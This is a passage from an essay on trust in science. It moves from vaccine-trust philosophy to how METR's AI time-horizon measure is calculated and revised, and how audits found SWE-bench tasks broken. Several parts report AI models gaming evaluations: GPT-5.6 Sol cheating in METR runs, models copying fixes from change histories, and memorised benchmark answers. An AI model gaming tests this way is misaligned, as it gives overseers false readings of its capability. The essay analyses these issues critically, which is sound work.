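People can also trust through someone else. According to *Well-Ordered Science and Public Trust in Science*, if a journalist has warranted trust in a scientist, and her readers have strong reasons to think so, then the readers' trust in the scientist is warranted too. A mother could rely on her family doctor in the same way. Trust can therefore be warranted when the public can't judge competence, but only if someone in the chain can and the others have good reasons to rely on that person. Much of the British press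 was an unreliable intermediary in 2002.

People may distrust even competent help. During the Ebola outbreak of 2013–2016, which killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa, many people in Sierra Leone and Liberia stayed away from clinics or hid their illness, and some villagers in Guinea kept doctors out by force. Montuschi (2023) explains in *How to trust the experts without being one of them?* that Western medicine and the institutions behind it were not part of these communities' social experience. Evidence that a treatment worked would not by itself have given people a reason to trust the strangers who brought it.

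Distrust is sometimes the right response. At Love Canal, a neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump in Niagara Falls, New York, scientists repeatedly assured residents that their homes were safe. *When is it rational to distrust scientists* (2026) concludes that the residents were right to distrust them, because the scientists had either reasoned badly or held different values from the residents. A campaign to raise trust in science would have been bad for those residents.

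### Contessa's social approach

In *It Takes a Village to Trust Science* (2021), the philosopher Gabriele Contessa argues that trust in science is mainly a relationship between a society, or groups within it, and science as an institution. He thinks it is a mistake to begin with what each parent should believe. Individuals largely pick up their attitude from the people around them. A society trusts science if it routinely acts on what the relevant experts know, even if most of its members have no particular opinion of scientists.

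His main example is chlorofluorocarbons, gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. In the 1970s scientists found that these gases were destroying the ozone layer, which shields people from harmful sunlight. Governments agreed to restrict them in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and companies developed substitutes, without anyone having to persuade consumers to learn the chemistry.

Contessa objects that remedies aimed at persuading individuals assume science is more trustworthy than it is. Drug companies pay for much medical research, and journals prefer surprising results. Contessa also objects that these remedies ask too much of citizens, who can't investigate every vaccine and medicine themselves. Telling citizens to follow the scientific consensus doesn't solve this problem, because nineteenth-century anthropologists largely agreed on false claims about race and intelligence. Some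 people dissented then, but most sound conclusions have dissenters too, so a layperson would need another way to tell a reliable consensus from an unreliable one.

Contessa also imagines Aaron, who grew up in a religious community that regards science as an enemy. A leaflet on vaccine safety may never reach Aaron, and if it does, it may only confirm his suspicions. Contessa would rather improve what he calls society's socio-epistemic infrastructure, meaning the norms and institutions that help reliable information to spread. This could involve more public funding of research, limits on lobbying, and health care in which doctors don't profit from their advice. In a piece for Open for Debate, *What's The Social Approach to Public Trust in Science?* (2022), he describes a doctor who is too busy to discuss parents' worries about vaccines and brushes them aside, so the parents turn to anti-vaccine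 groups online. Telling the parents to trust doctors wouldn't solve the doctor's lack of time.

The MMR case partly supports Contessa, since legal funding and poor reporting both did damage that individual parents could hardly undo. But Britain already had the kind of public health service he recommends, and the scare happened there anyway. He doesn't claim that public health care is enough, but the case shows how hard it is to say in advance which reforms would work. The ozone example is only one success, and cheap substitutes made it easier. Contessa replies that the cheap substitutes gave industry little incentive to turn the public against the science.

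Contessa's account is better at explaining why people trust science than when they should. Aaron's neighbours pass on their distrust by habit, much as people elsewhere pass on their trust. To say that one habit is better, Contessa has to say that the science is reliable, which is one of Irzik and Kurtulmus's conditions. The two accounts fit together quite well, since Irzik and Kurtulmus describe what warranted trust is and Contessa describes the institutions that could let people have it without learning epidemiology themselves.

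### Do shared values invite partisan science?

Enhanced trust requires scientists to share the public's view of the risks, but the public may not have a single view. Suppose that half of a country would release a batch of vaccine only if the chance of contamination were below 1%, while the other half would accept anything below 9%. If the chance is 5%, the laboratory will fail to satisfy one half whether it calls the batch safe or unsafe. If it always sides with the same half, the other half may start to see it as a political opponent.

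Some philosophers propose that scientists should use values that have democratic support. *How to Not Secure Public Trust in Science* (2023) argues that polarisation and marginalisation prevent this from securing public trust. In the example, if the 9% threshold won a narrow vote, the losing half would have no reason to think that scientists share its concerns.

In the US, Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026) report in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States* that overall trust in scientists has stayed high and stable for half a century, but that a partisan divide has opened. Democrats think the divide is more than twice as large as it is. Heterodox Academy, which campaigns for open inquiry in universities, warns that public trust in scientists is conditional and that scientific institutions can lose it if they use it to promote political causes. This prediction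 comes from an advocacy group, but it is plausible, because people who merely rely on scientists' competence may not want their political guidance.

As Metzen explains, Douglas lets values help decide whether the evidence is sufficient, but doesn't let them replace evidence. A researcher who dislikes vaccines could ask for more proof of safety, but she couldn't treat Wakefield's twelve cases as strong proof of harm. She could still treat one error as so serious that no study would ever satisfy her. Scientists could make this harder by stating their threshold for sufficient evidence before they see the results and applying the same threshold to findings they like.

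Branch argues that the ideal of value-free science hinders enhanced trust because it excludes social values from the evaluation and communication of evidence. If scientists have to weigh errors anyway, concealing how they do it gives the public less information for judging whether to trust them.

### Trust without shared values

Metzen argues that scientists can earn genuine trust from people whose values they don't share. She draws on the philosopher Katherine Hawley, for whom trusting someone means believing they have a commitment and relying on them to meet it. Scientists take on commitments with their job, such as assessing evidence properly and following the standards of their field. A patient can trust a surgeon to operate carefully because that is the surgeon's job, whether or not the surgeon is fond of her. Similarly, a mother can trust researchers to do objective work without thinking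 they care about her child as she does.

Some distrust has little to do with values. Metzen borrows Stephen John's example of a parent who believes that good scientists take every dissenter seriously, however far-fetched their views. The parent reads how the medical profession treated Wakefield and concludes that it has broken its own rules. It would be more useful to explain to this parent that science needs shared standards as well as open debate, and what Wakefield did to lose his licence, than to offer assurance that doctors care about children, which is not what the parent doubts.

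Metzen thinks that objectivity and shared values can both support trust, and that trust based on shared values is "thicker" because it depends on the scientist's goodwill. Parents who feel that their child is at risk may reasonably want this thicker trust. But scientists often don't know their audience's values, or face an audience that disagrees, and they can still be trustworthy in the thinner sense, which rests on objectivity.

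John has argued for high, fixed standards of evidence, so that people with very different values can accept what scientists say. The imaginary laboratory could call a batch clean only when the chance of contamination was below 0.1%, which would satisfy even someone who thought that releasing a contaminated batch was 1,000 times worse than wasting a clean one. But it could not then clear the batch with a 5% chance of contamination, even in an epidemic when most people would want to use it. Scientists can also make a more modest claim. In 2001 the Medical Research Council said that the evidence did not support a link between MMR and autism. Parents with very different values could accept that statement, but a mother asking whether the vaccine was safe might still have wanted more.

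## METR's time horizon: what accuracy means when the truth cannot be checked directly

Hviid and colleagues could look up in a register which Danish children had an autism diagnosis. An evaluator of AI models has to set a model some tasks, count its successes and calculate a number from them, and there is no independent record of the model's capability to compare that number with.

The best-known number of this kind comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. METR's chart shows this length growing exponentially since 2019. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, Wall Street investors study the chart closely and AI companies have competed to outscore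 one another on it.

On the correspondence view, METR's time horizon is accurate if it matches reality, but checking this requires specifying what it is supposed to measure. It could be how often the model would succeed if METR reran the same tests, how good the model is at a certain kind of work, or how much of a programmer's job the model could do. The evidence differs a lot across these three.

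### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR begins with a collection of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can mark. David Rein, a researcher at METR, gave some examples in an interview with Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking the file most likely to contain a password from a short list of file names takes a person a few seconds. Writing 20 or 30 lines of code to process a small table of data takes an experienced data scientist a few minutes. One of the hardest tasks, repairing a neural network after someone has scrambled its embeddings (the lists of numbers it uses to represent words), takes a machine-learning engineer about eight hours.

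METR pays skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks with much the same instructions and tools as the AI. In the original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, it paid them extra for speed or success. According to a review of that study, a tester failed by giving up, submitting a wrong answer or running out of time after eight hours. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one tester needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), while the ordinary average is two and a half. Rein says METR uses the geometric mean so that a few very slow people don't dominate the result. For some tasks METR has no reliable times, so it relies on experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

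The AI model then attempts each task six times, with software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page for its current figures, describes how staff check the runs for reward hacks, in which a model gets credit without properly doing the task. Software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before METR settles the scores.

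Finally, METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of task length. If *t* is the length of a task, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, then

P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*]

When *t* equals *h*, the expression in brackets is 2 and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the same curve passes through 80%, and it is always shorter than *h*.

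### A worked example

On METR's original tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% time horizon of 27 minutes. These two points determine the curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so (289/27)^*β* must equal 4, which makes *β* about 0.58. Halving a task's length therefore multiplies the model's odds of success by about 1.5. For a one-hour task, the odds are about 2.5 to 1, or about a 71% chance of success. For an eight-hour task, the chance is about 43%.

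The 4 hours 49 minutes is how long the task takes people, not how long the model works on its own. AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. METR reports that OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

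The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that the chart leaves out the main weakness of these systems, their unreliability. Extending the curve for Opus 4.5 to a 99% chance of success gives a task length of about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would distort the result, so the seven-second figure is only an extrapolation. Still, it shows that someone who needs near-perfect work can infer little from a 50% horizon of almost five hours.

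### How much the published values have changed

In January 2026 METR added more tasks and moved to new testing software. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives horizons 35% and 57% lower than before for two versions of GPT-4, 55% higher for GPT-5, and 11% higher for Opus 4.5. The models were the same, so these differences came from the measurement. METR noted that the new values mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, which is a fair defence of each value separately. Together, however, the changes made progress look faster, because they lowered the horizons of an old model, GPT-4, and raised that of a recent one, GPT-5. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to those of the two GPT-4 versions grew by factors of about 2.4 and 3.6. On the new tasks, the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, close to the seven months in the original study, but every 89 days since 2024.

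In March METR found a mistake in its curve-fitting involving regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' less. According to the note, the results depend more on such choices as models succeed at more of the tasks. Suppose, for example, that a model succeeds at 80% of one-hour tasks and METR has few longer tasks to try it on. If its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, its 50% horizon is 4 hours. If they fall by only a third, it is nearly 11 hours. Both curves fit the one-hour results equally well, and METR would need longer tasks to tell which is right.

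METR had few long tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that its original tasks had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. Even after the January additions, only 5 of 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If a model solves three of five such tasks, its true success rate on tasks that long could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

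The estimate for Opus 4.5, in the middle of the range, held up better. Its published horizon rose from 4 hours 49 minutes to about 5 hours 20 minutes in January, then fell to about 4.9 hours after the March correction. Metavert gives the interval around the last value as 2.7 to 10.4 hours, so the revisions were much smaller than the uncertainty METR had already reported.

Cheating made a bigger difference than either revision. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it got a horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated. The highest value is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to a year and a half of progress if horizons double every four months. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

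More runs wouldn't have settled which value was right, because that depends on what METR decides to measure. A model that cheats hasn't done the task, so there is a good case for scoring the run as a failure. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly and cheated because that was easier, in which case a failure would understate its ability. Scoring the run as a success credits the model with work nobody saw it do. Leaving the run out doesn't help much either if models cheat mostly on the hardest tasks, because METR has few of those.

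Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measure on 20 November with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relying on a report in The Information, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Longer tasks should reduce the guesswork at the top of the curve, but they make the human times harder to measure, because paying several experts to spend weeks on the same task is expensive. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the new tasks as ones that METR *estimated* would take people far longer.

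### Would METR get the same number again?

METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so anyone who doubts a time horizon can redo the calculation and should get the same result. As with the Corps of Engineers' cost-benefit ratios, a matching result shows only that METR followed its rule.

A different team with its own tasks and testers would probably get a different number. METR has tried the method on other kinds of work and found similar exponential trends but different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The trend therefore seems more repeatable than the level, partly because some errors don't affect it. If METR's testers took twice as long as they should have on every task, every horizon would be too long by a factor of two, but the doubling time would still be correct, just as the faulty bathroom scale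 still measured changes in weight correctly.

Errors that grow with task length don't cancel. Suppose three testers would need 4, 6 and 20 hours for a task, and METR stops them after eight. The third tester counts as a failure, so METR records the geometric mean of 4 and 6, which is 4.9 hours. With all three times, the mean would have been 7.8 hours. This doesn't happen on a ten-minute task. The time limit could therefore make long tasks look shorter than they are, and the most capable models look weaker. Rein told Filan that it would be good to use the information from failed attempts, but that METR would need more testers to do it well. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long than too short, because its testers lack the background knowledge that someone in the job would have. These errors have opposite effects, and nobody knows their sizes well enough to determine the net effect.

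Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks the human times are the weakest part of the study because METR based them on a very small and biased sample of its own researchers' peers. METR says that most of its testers went to one of the world's top 100 universities, which suggests that they aren't typical programmers. If they are faster, each horizon is shorter than it would be if METR had timed typical programmers. But that alone wouldn't create an exponential trend where there was none.

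### Does it measure a real ability?

Filan questioned using time to measure difficulty. Multiplying 67 by 34 by hand takes a couple of minutes. Solving a simple differential equation may take about as long for someone who knows how, but far fewer people do. Under METR's method, the two tasks would count as about equally hard.

Rein agreed that this is how the measure works and said it was largely the purpose. AI models can solve Mathematical Olympiad problems that very few people can, yet they have often failed at ordinary jobs with many steps. Other benchmarks already track a model's expertise. METR wanted to leave expertise out as far as possible and measure something closer to the ability to complete a long piece of work, which Rein loosely compared to the number of actions a task requires. He was cautious about this idea and admitted that some of METR's long tasks depend more on specialist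 knowledge than on many steps.

Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, written after the first version of the chart, praised the care that had gone into METR's tasks but called the approach a flawed premise. One task he admired is to write software that processes payments from different time zones and currencies without counting any twice. Its full specification runs to 3,000 words, and its human time in METR's data is 23 hours 37 minutes. The task seems harder than sorting a small table, but it is less clear that a model's success on it depends on the 23 hours rather than on, say, how well the model handles time zones.

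Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, offer a way to make this doubt more precise. They argue that a capability is a disposition, like the fragility of a wine glass. A glass is fragile even in a cupboard, because it would break if someone hit it hard enough. Measuring its fragility means finding out how the chance of breaking changes with the force of the blow. To measure a model's ability at arithmetic, an evaluator should likewise form a hypothesis about what makes sums hard, such as the number of digits, measure that feature independently, and find out how success changes as it varies. In their notation, the evaluator wants to know *p*(*v* | *π*, *θ*), the probability of a behaviour *v* given features *π* of the situation and properties *θ* of the system. An average score doesn't provide this, because two models may both get 60% on a maths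 test when one fails at long sums and the other misreads badly worded questions.

By this standard, the time horizon is better than an average score. METR varies the length of the tasks, measures length by timing people instead of watching the model, and works out how the model's success changes with it. But while a hard blow causes a glass to break, a model doesn't fail *because* a person would need four hours for the task. It must fail because of something that tends to go with length.

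Longer tasks may be harder because they have more steps, which give a model more chances to make a fatal mistake. A model with a 99% chance of getting through each step has an 80% chance of completing 22 steps and a 50% chance of completing 69, so its 50% horizon should be about three times its 80% horizon. The ratio is the same for any fixed chance of failure per step. But Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost eleven times its 80% horizon, so its success fell much more slowly with length than a fixed chance of failure would predict. Some short tasks must have been hard for it and some long ones easy, for reasons other than the number of steps. GPT-5's results on tasks of about two hours fit this explanation, since it always solved some of them and never solved others. The time horizon therefore seems to reflect a real tendency for longer tasks to be harder for models, but it also reflects other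 sources of difficulty that nobody has identified.

Even if METR found the right cause, a model with twice the horizon might not be twice as capable. Each degree Celsius is an equal step in temperature, but nobody has shown that each hour of task length is an equal step in ability. If it were, the gain from Opus 4.5 (about 5 hours) to Opus 4.6 (about 12 hours), which Anthropic released three months later, would be larger than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5. If each *doubling* is an equal step instead, the same gain is a little over one step, about as much as going from 5 minutes to 12. Both scales put the models in the same order, but progress is accelerating sharply on the first and fairly steady on the second. The chart can't show which is true of ability itself. Perhaps ability has no natural scale, and one programmer can be better than another without being any particular number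 of times better.

According to Rein, METR wanted one vertical axis that could cover many years of progress, because models soon reach the top of an ordinary benchmark. Hours of human work also mean something outside the test, which a score of 60% does not. METR compared different curves and found that an exponential fitted its early data much better than a straight line. That is evidence about how fast task lengths have grown, and METR can defend it without claiming that ability has grown at the same rate. But Marcus complained in 2025 that METR's blog and tweets had dropped the careful qualifications in its technical report. Many people who share the chart want to know about AI ability in general, so they easily read it as showing how fast that ability has grown.

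### Does it predict performance at work?

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin quotes METR's list of the differences: a computer can mark every task, the model never has to deal with other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program runs tests on it. It warns that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily work. It thinks AI should be compared to a new employee or a freelance contractor who has never seen the project.

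The horizon can be compared with recent figures from AI companies on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents complete its research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

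The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used such figures to argue that the chart badly exaggerates what AI can do at work. He puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear instructions and faulty tools. He compares these with values 41 and 33 times as long, which are extrapolated from another index, not measured by METR. The longest 80% horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times his figure for OpenAI, but for a different company's model.

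Part of this gap comes from whose hours people are counting. Naam notes that, by one estimate, an expert who knows a project may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers. At that speed, a tester's 40-hour week of work would take a researcher on the project about 4 hours. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra would then imply a success rate of at least 50% on the two-to-four-hour tasks, and OpenAI reports 46%. This calculation is rough because OpenAI's hours are estimates and its staff may have used several models. At an 80% success rate, which most employers care about more than 50%, the correction would still leave Naam's extrapolated values three or four times too long.

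METR's November update also includes tasks that a computer can't grade. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed these tests and wasn't surprised by the results. The tests make METR's evaluation more relevant to real research but also more dependent on METR's opinion, because its staff have to judge whether a model's design is useful.

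So a manager could reasonably use the time horizon to tell which of two models is likely to be better at programming, and perhaps to guess that next year's models will be better still, but not to decide how many programmers to employ.

### Measuring without a standard

Physicists also had to develop the thermometer without a reference standard, because they had no way to find the true temperature except with thermometers. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault made progress in the 1840s by testing whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made from different sorts of glass disagreed at high temperatures, even though they matched at the freezing and boiling points of water. Air thermometers agreed much better, even with air of different densities. Regnault had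 shown that the mercury thermometers couldn't all be right, though he hadn't proved that the air thermometers gave the true temperature.

Several teams could run a similar test by building time-horizon suites from different tasks and checking whether their results agree. METR's work in other domains suggests that the doubling times would agree more closely than the horizons. That would be a good reason to trust claims about the trend more than claims about the horizon's length in hours.

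Agreement with a different kind of measure could also help. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many benchmarks into a single Capabilities Index. According to Naam, a rise of about five points on that index goes with a doubling of the 80% horizon among the models METR has measured. This would be strong support if the two measures were likely to make different mistakes, but both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can mark, and AI developers train their models heavily on such tasks. If models are worse at other work, neither measure will show it. Their agreement therefore adds less than it seems to, as it would between two of Goldman's experts who learned from the same teacher.

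Asking users isn't a good substitute. In another METR study, which Filan mentions, software developers were bad at estimating how much AI had helped them.

Prediction is a harder test, because nobody can adjust the measure to fit results that don't exist yet. The original study gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, a horizon of about 50 minutes. At one doubling every seven months, the best models of September 2026 should have had horizons of five or six hours. METR now puts GPT-6 Astra at about a working week, though on a different set of tasks. The chart correctly predicted continued growth but badly underestimated its speed. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR staff member wrote that her 14 January forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative a month later. Predicting something else, such as how often agents succeed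 at OpenAI, would be a harder test than predicting the next point on the same chart.

*The Tangle of Science* (2022), by Nancy Cartwright, Jeremy Hardie, Eleonora Montuschi and colleagues, gives a more general account of what can support a measure. It argues that scientific method, rigour and objectivity aren't enough to explain why science is reliable. A scientific product, such as a measure, a model or a vaccine, is reliable for a particular job when a dense network of other work supports it, including concepts, instruments, data, theories and practical know-how. No single part of the network has to be certain, because the parts support one another and have been useful elsewhere. A modern thermometer has this kind of support from the theory of heat, the chemistry of glass, and thousands of industrial processes that would fail if thermometers were inaccurate.

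This seems to describe METR's position better than the idea of a single decisive check does. Its network includes the timed human attempts, the reviews for cheating, the work on messier tasks and other domains, and now the companies' figures on real research. The network still has gaps, because there is no accepted theory of why long tasks are harder for models, and human times are scarce for the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models. The account also explains how the measure can be reliable for one purpose and not another. The network supports using the horizon to rank programming models much more strongly than using it to forecast jobs.

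Cartwright and colleagues give no rule for how much support is enough, and a dense network can still be unsound if all its parts share a mistake. The physicians who agreed with Edward Clarke about women's education also supported one another. For the time horizon, the most valuable additional support would therefore come from people who expect the measure to fail, such as researchers who doubt that software tasks reveal much about other work. Outsiders may also find it hard to judge how well the parts of such a network fit together, so many readers will find METR's own conduct easier to assess.

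### Corrections, withheld numbers and peer review

A published correction shows that an evaluator made a mistake, but also that someone looked for mistakes and was willing to admit one. After METR's March correction, readers should have trusted the earlier figures less, but could reasonably trust METR's honesty more. METR also raised the horizons of some recent models in January and lowered them in March, which one would not expect from an organisation determined to make AI look as powerful as possible. But a correction is weak evidence of competence. If an evaluator had to correct a major error every month, readers should not rely on its numbers, however honest it was about the errors.

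Declining to endorse some estimates can make the others more credible. Suppose two evaluators each produce ten estimates, seven of them sound. The first endorses all ten, so a reader who picks one has a 70% chance of getting a sound estimate. The second declines to endorse two of the three bad estimates and, by mistake, one of the good ones. Six of its seven endorsed estimates are sound, which raises the reader's chance to about 86%. METR's refusal to endorse any of the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol should raise trust in the same way, provided that METR withholds endorsement because estimates are unsound and not because they are unwelcome. Readers can't always tell which. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, as METR disclosed, and even an honest evaluator may leave things out under such an arrangement. With GPT-5.6 Sol, METR published the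 three values and explained how they differed, so readers could see why it didn't endorse them.

A value on METR's chart can spread across social media in an hour without its confidence interval, so some readers may never see the warnings that came with it. Rein wrote of one result that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it", which suggests that many people hadn't believed the earlier warning.

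METR published the January revision, the March correction and the November update on its own website without journal peer review. This should lower trust somewhat, since referees might have asked for more human times or questioned the choice of tasks before the numbers became famous. But peer review didn't stop *The Lancet* from publishing Wakefield's paper, and referees could easily have missed the mistake in METR's curve-fitting because they don't usually rerun an author's calculations. New models also appear so often that a journal article about one would probably be out of date by publication.

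It matters more whether competent critics can find mistakes, before or after publication. Anyone can download METR's data and fit a different curve, but METR keeps most of the tasks private so that developers don't train models on them. Critics can therefore check how METR calculated the horizon from the scores, but they have to trust METR that the tasks were fair, that the instructions were clear, and that the runs it scored as cheating really were cheating. A journal referee who sees only the finished paper can't check these things either. METR could let a few outside specialists inspect the private tasks and a random sample of disputed runs, and publish what they find.

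## SWE-bench, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3: when experts agree on a flawed or disputed test

For most of 2025, AI developers agreed that SWE-bench Verified was a good test of programming ability. They announced their scores on it when they released new models, and outside researchers who examined it thought it was mostly sound. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create it, reported that many of its tasks were broken, and stopped using it. This is a difficult case for Rorty's view of objectivity as unforced agreement, because nearly everyone had accepted a test that turned out to be faulty.

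### How SWE-bench scores a task

Researchers built the original SWE-bench in 2023 from real repairs to twelve open-source programs written in Python. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, users report bugs and others submit fixes, often with tests that check whether the fix works. In SWE-bench, an AI model gets the bug report and the program as it was before the repair, and writes its own fix. The evaluator then runs two sets of tests that the model hasn't seen. One set failed before the human repair and should now pass. The other passed before and should still pass, which checks that the model hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

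Some of these tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had three software developers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. These became SWE-bench Verified, which SWE-bench's website describes as a set "for reliable evaluation". Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, were confident that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They extrapolated from reading 40 of the tasks that none of five leading systems could solve, 14 of which they judged invalid.

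### What the audits found

In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limits or flaws in the tasks explained the small gain. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks.

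One of these tasks came from Pylint, a program that checks Python code. A user had reported that its diagrams left out some information about types. The programmer who fixed this wrote a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name, although the bug report never mentions it. A model that fixed the bug correctly but gave its function another name would fail. In another task, the tests cover three bugs, but the description mentions only one.

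The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the set. A model that passed only the sound tasks could score at most about 84%, and the best models were already at 80.9%. A further rise to 90% would mostly reflect an ability to guess or remember hidden names.

OpenAI looked only at tasks that models tend to fail, so it would have missed tests that let bad work through. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) (a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a program), four maintainers of three of the twelve programs reviewed fixes that had passed and would have rejected many of them. Maintainers can reject a working fix because its code is untidy, so the rejected fixes weren't all wrong. But maintainers expect more from a fix than passing the tests.

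OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also moved its public dashboard to this test, which CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* calls a "clearer signal" of advanced coding ability. In July, OpenAI withdrew its advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. AI agents working with a human researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and software engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. Some tasks had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that would pass an incomplete fix.

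The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks would score at most 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lenient tests and copying could each explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the programs' change histories.

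### OpenAI's stake in the audits

OpenAI sells models that these tests rank, and a company whose scores have stalled has an obvious reason to blame the test. OpenAI also chose which SWE-bench Verified tasks to audit based on where its own model had failed. However, it admitted that its GPT-5.2 model had seen some of the answers, and it publicly withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro five months after making it.

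Readers can check much of OpenAI's account themselves. Anyone can open Pylint's tests and find the line that loads `get_annotation`. Outsiders had also found similar faults. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, described an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. In one task, a programmer had once made the command "is not one of" do the same thing as "is one of". The tests dated from before anyone had corrected this, so a model had to reproduce the mistake to pass. The post included a plea to developers not to switch. A commenter later described auditing the entire set and finding 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. The commenter had told the benchmark's maintainers but got no reply.

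These critics add support in Goldman's sense, because they were in a position to catch a mistake by OpenAI. The LessWrong author chose tasks at random and used Claude, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, to help analyse them. Epoch AI's verdict may add less. Its web page on the test, *SWE-bench Verified*, now labels the test "Flawed" but also repeats the old estimate of a 5% to 10% error rate. If Epoch AI changed the label because of OpenAI's audit, the two verdicts are mostly one piece of evidence.

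### When developers train for the test

In the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it to control something. A school that is judged by its exam results may drill pupils on old exam papers, which makes the results a worse measure of how much the pupils know. Benchmark scores lose their meaning in the same way when a model learns the tasks themselves. This can happen without cheating, because SWE-bench tasks come from public code that AI developers collect in bulk to train their models, and that code includes the correct fixes.

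To find out how much of the test models had already seen, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. Given only the identification number of one task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the bug report and the exact fix. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the bug report didn't specify, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the later version of the program that introduced it.

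Memorised answers can also change how models rank. Suppose one model can fix 60% of the bugs it has never seen and has memorised the answers to 20% of the tasks. It scores 20% plus 60% of the remaining 80%, or 68%. A second model that can fix 65% of unseen bugs and has memorised nothing scores 65%, so a company choosing by score would buy the model that is worse at fixing new bugs.

### Who owned FrontierMath

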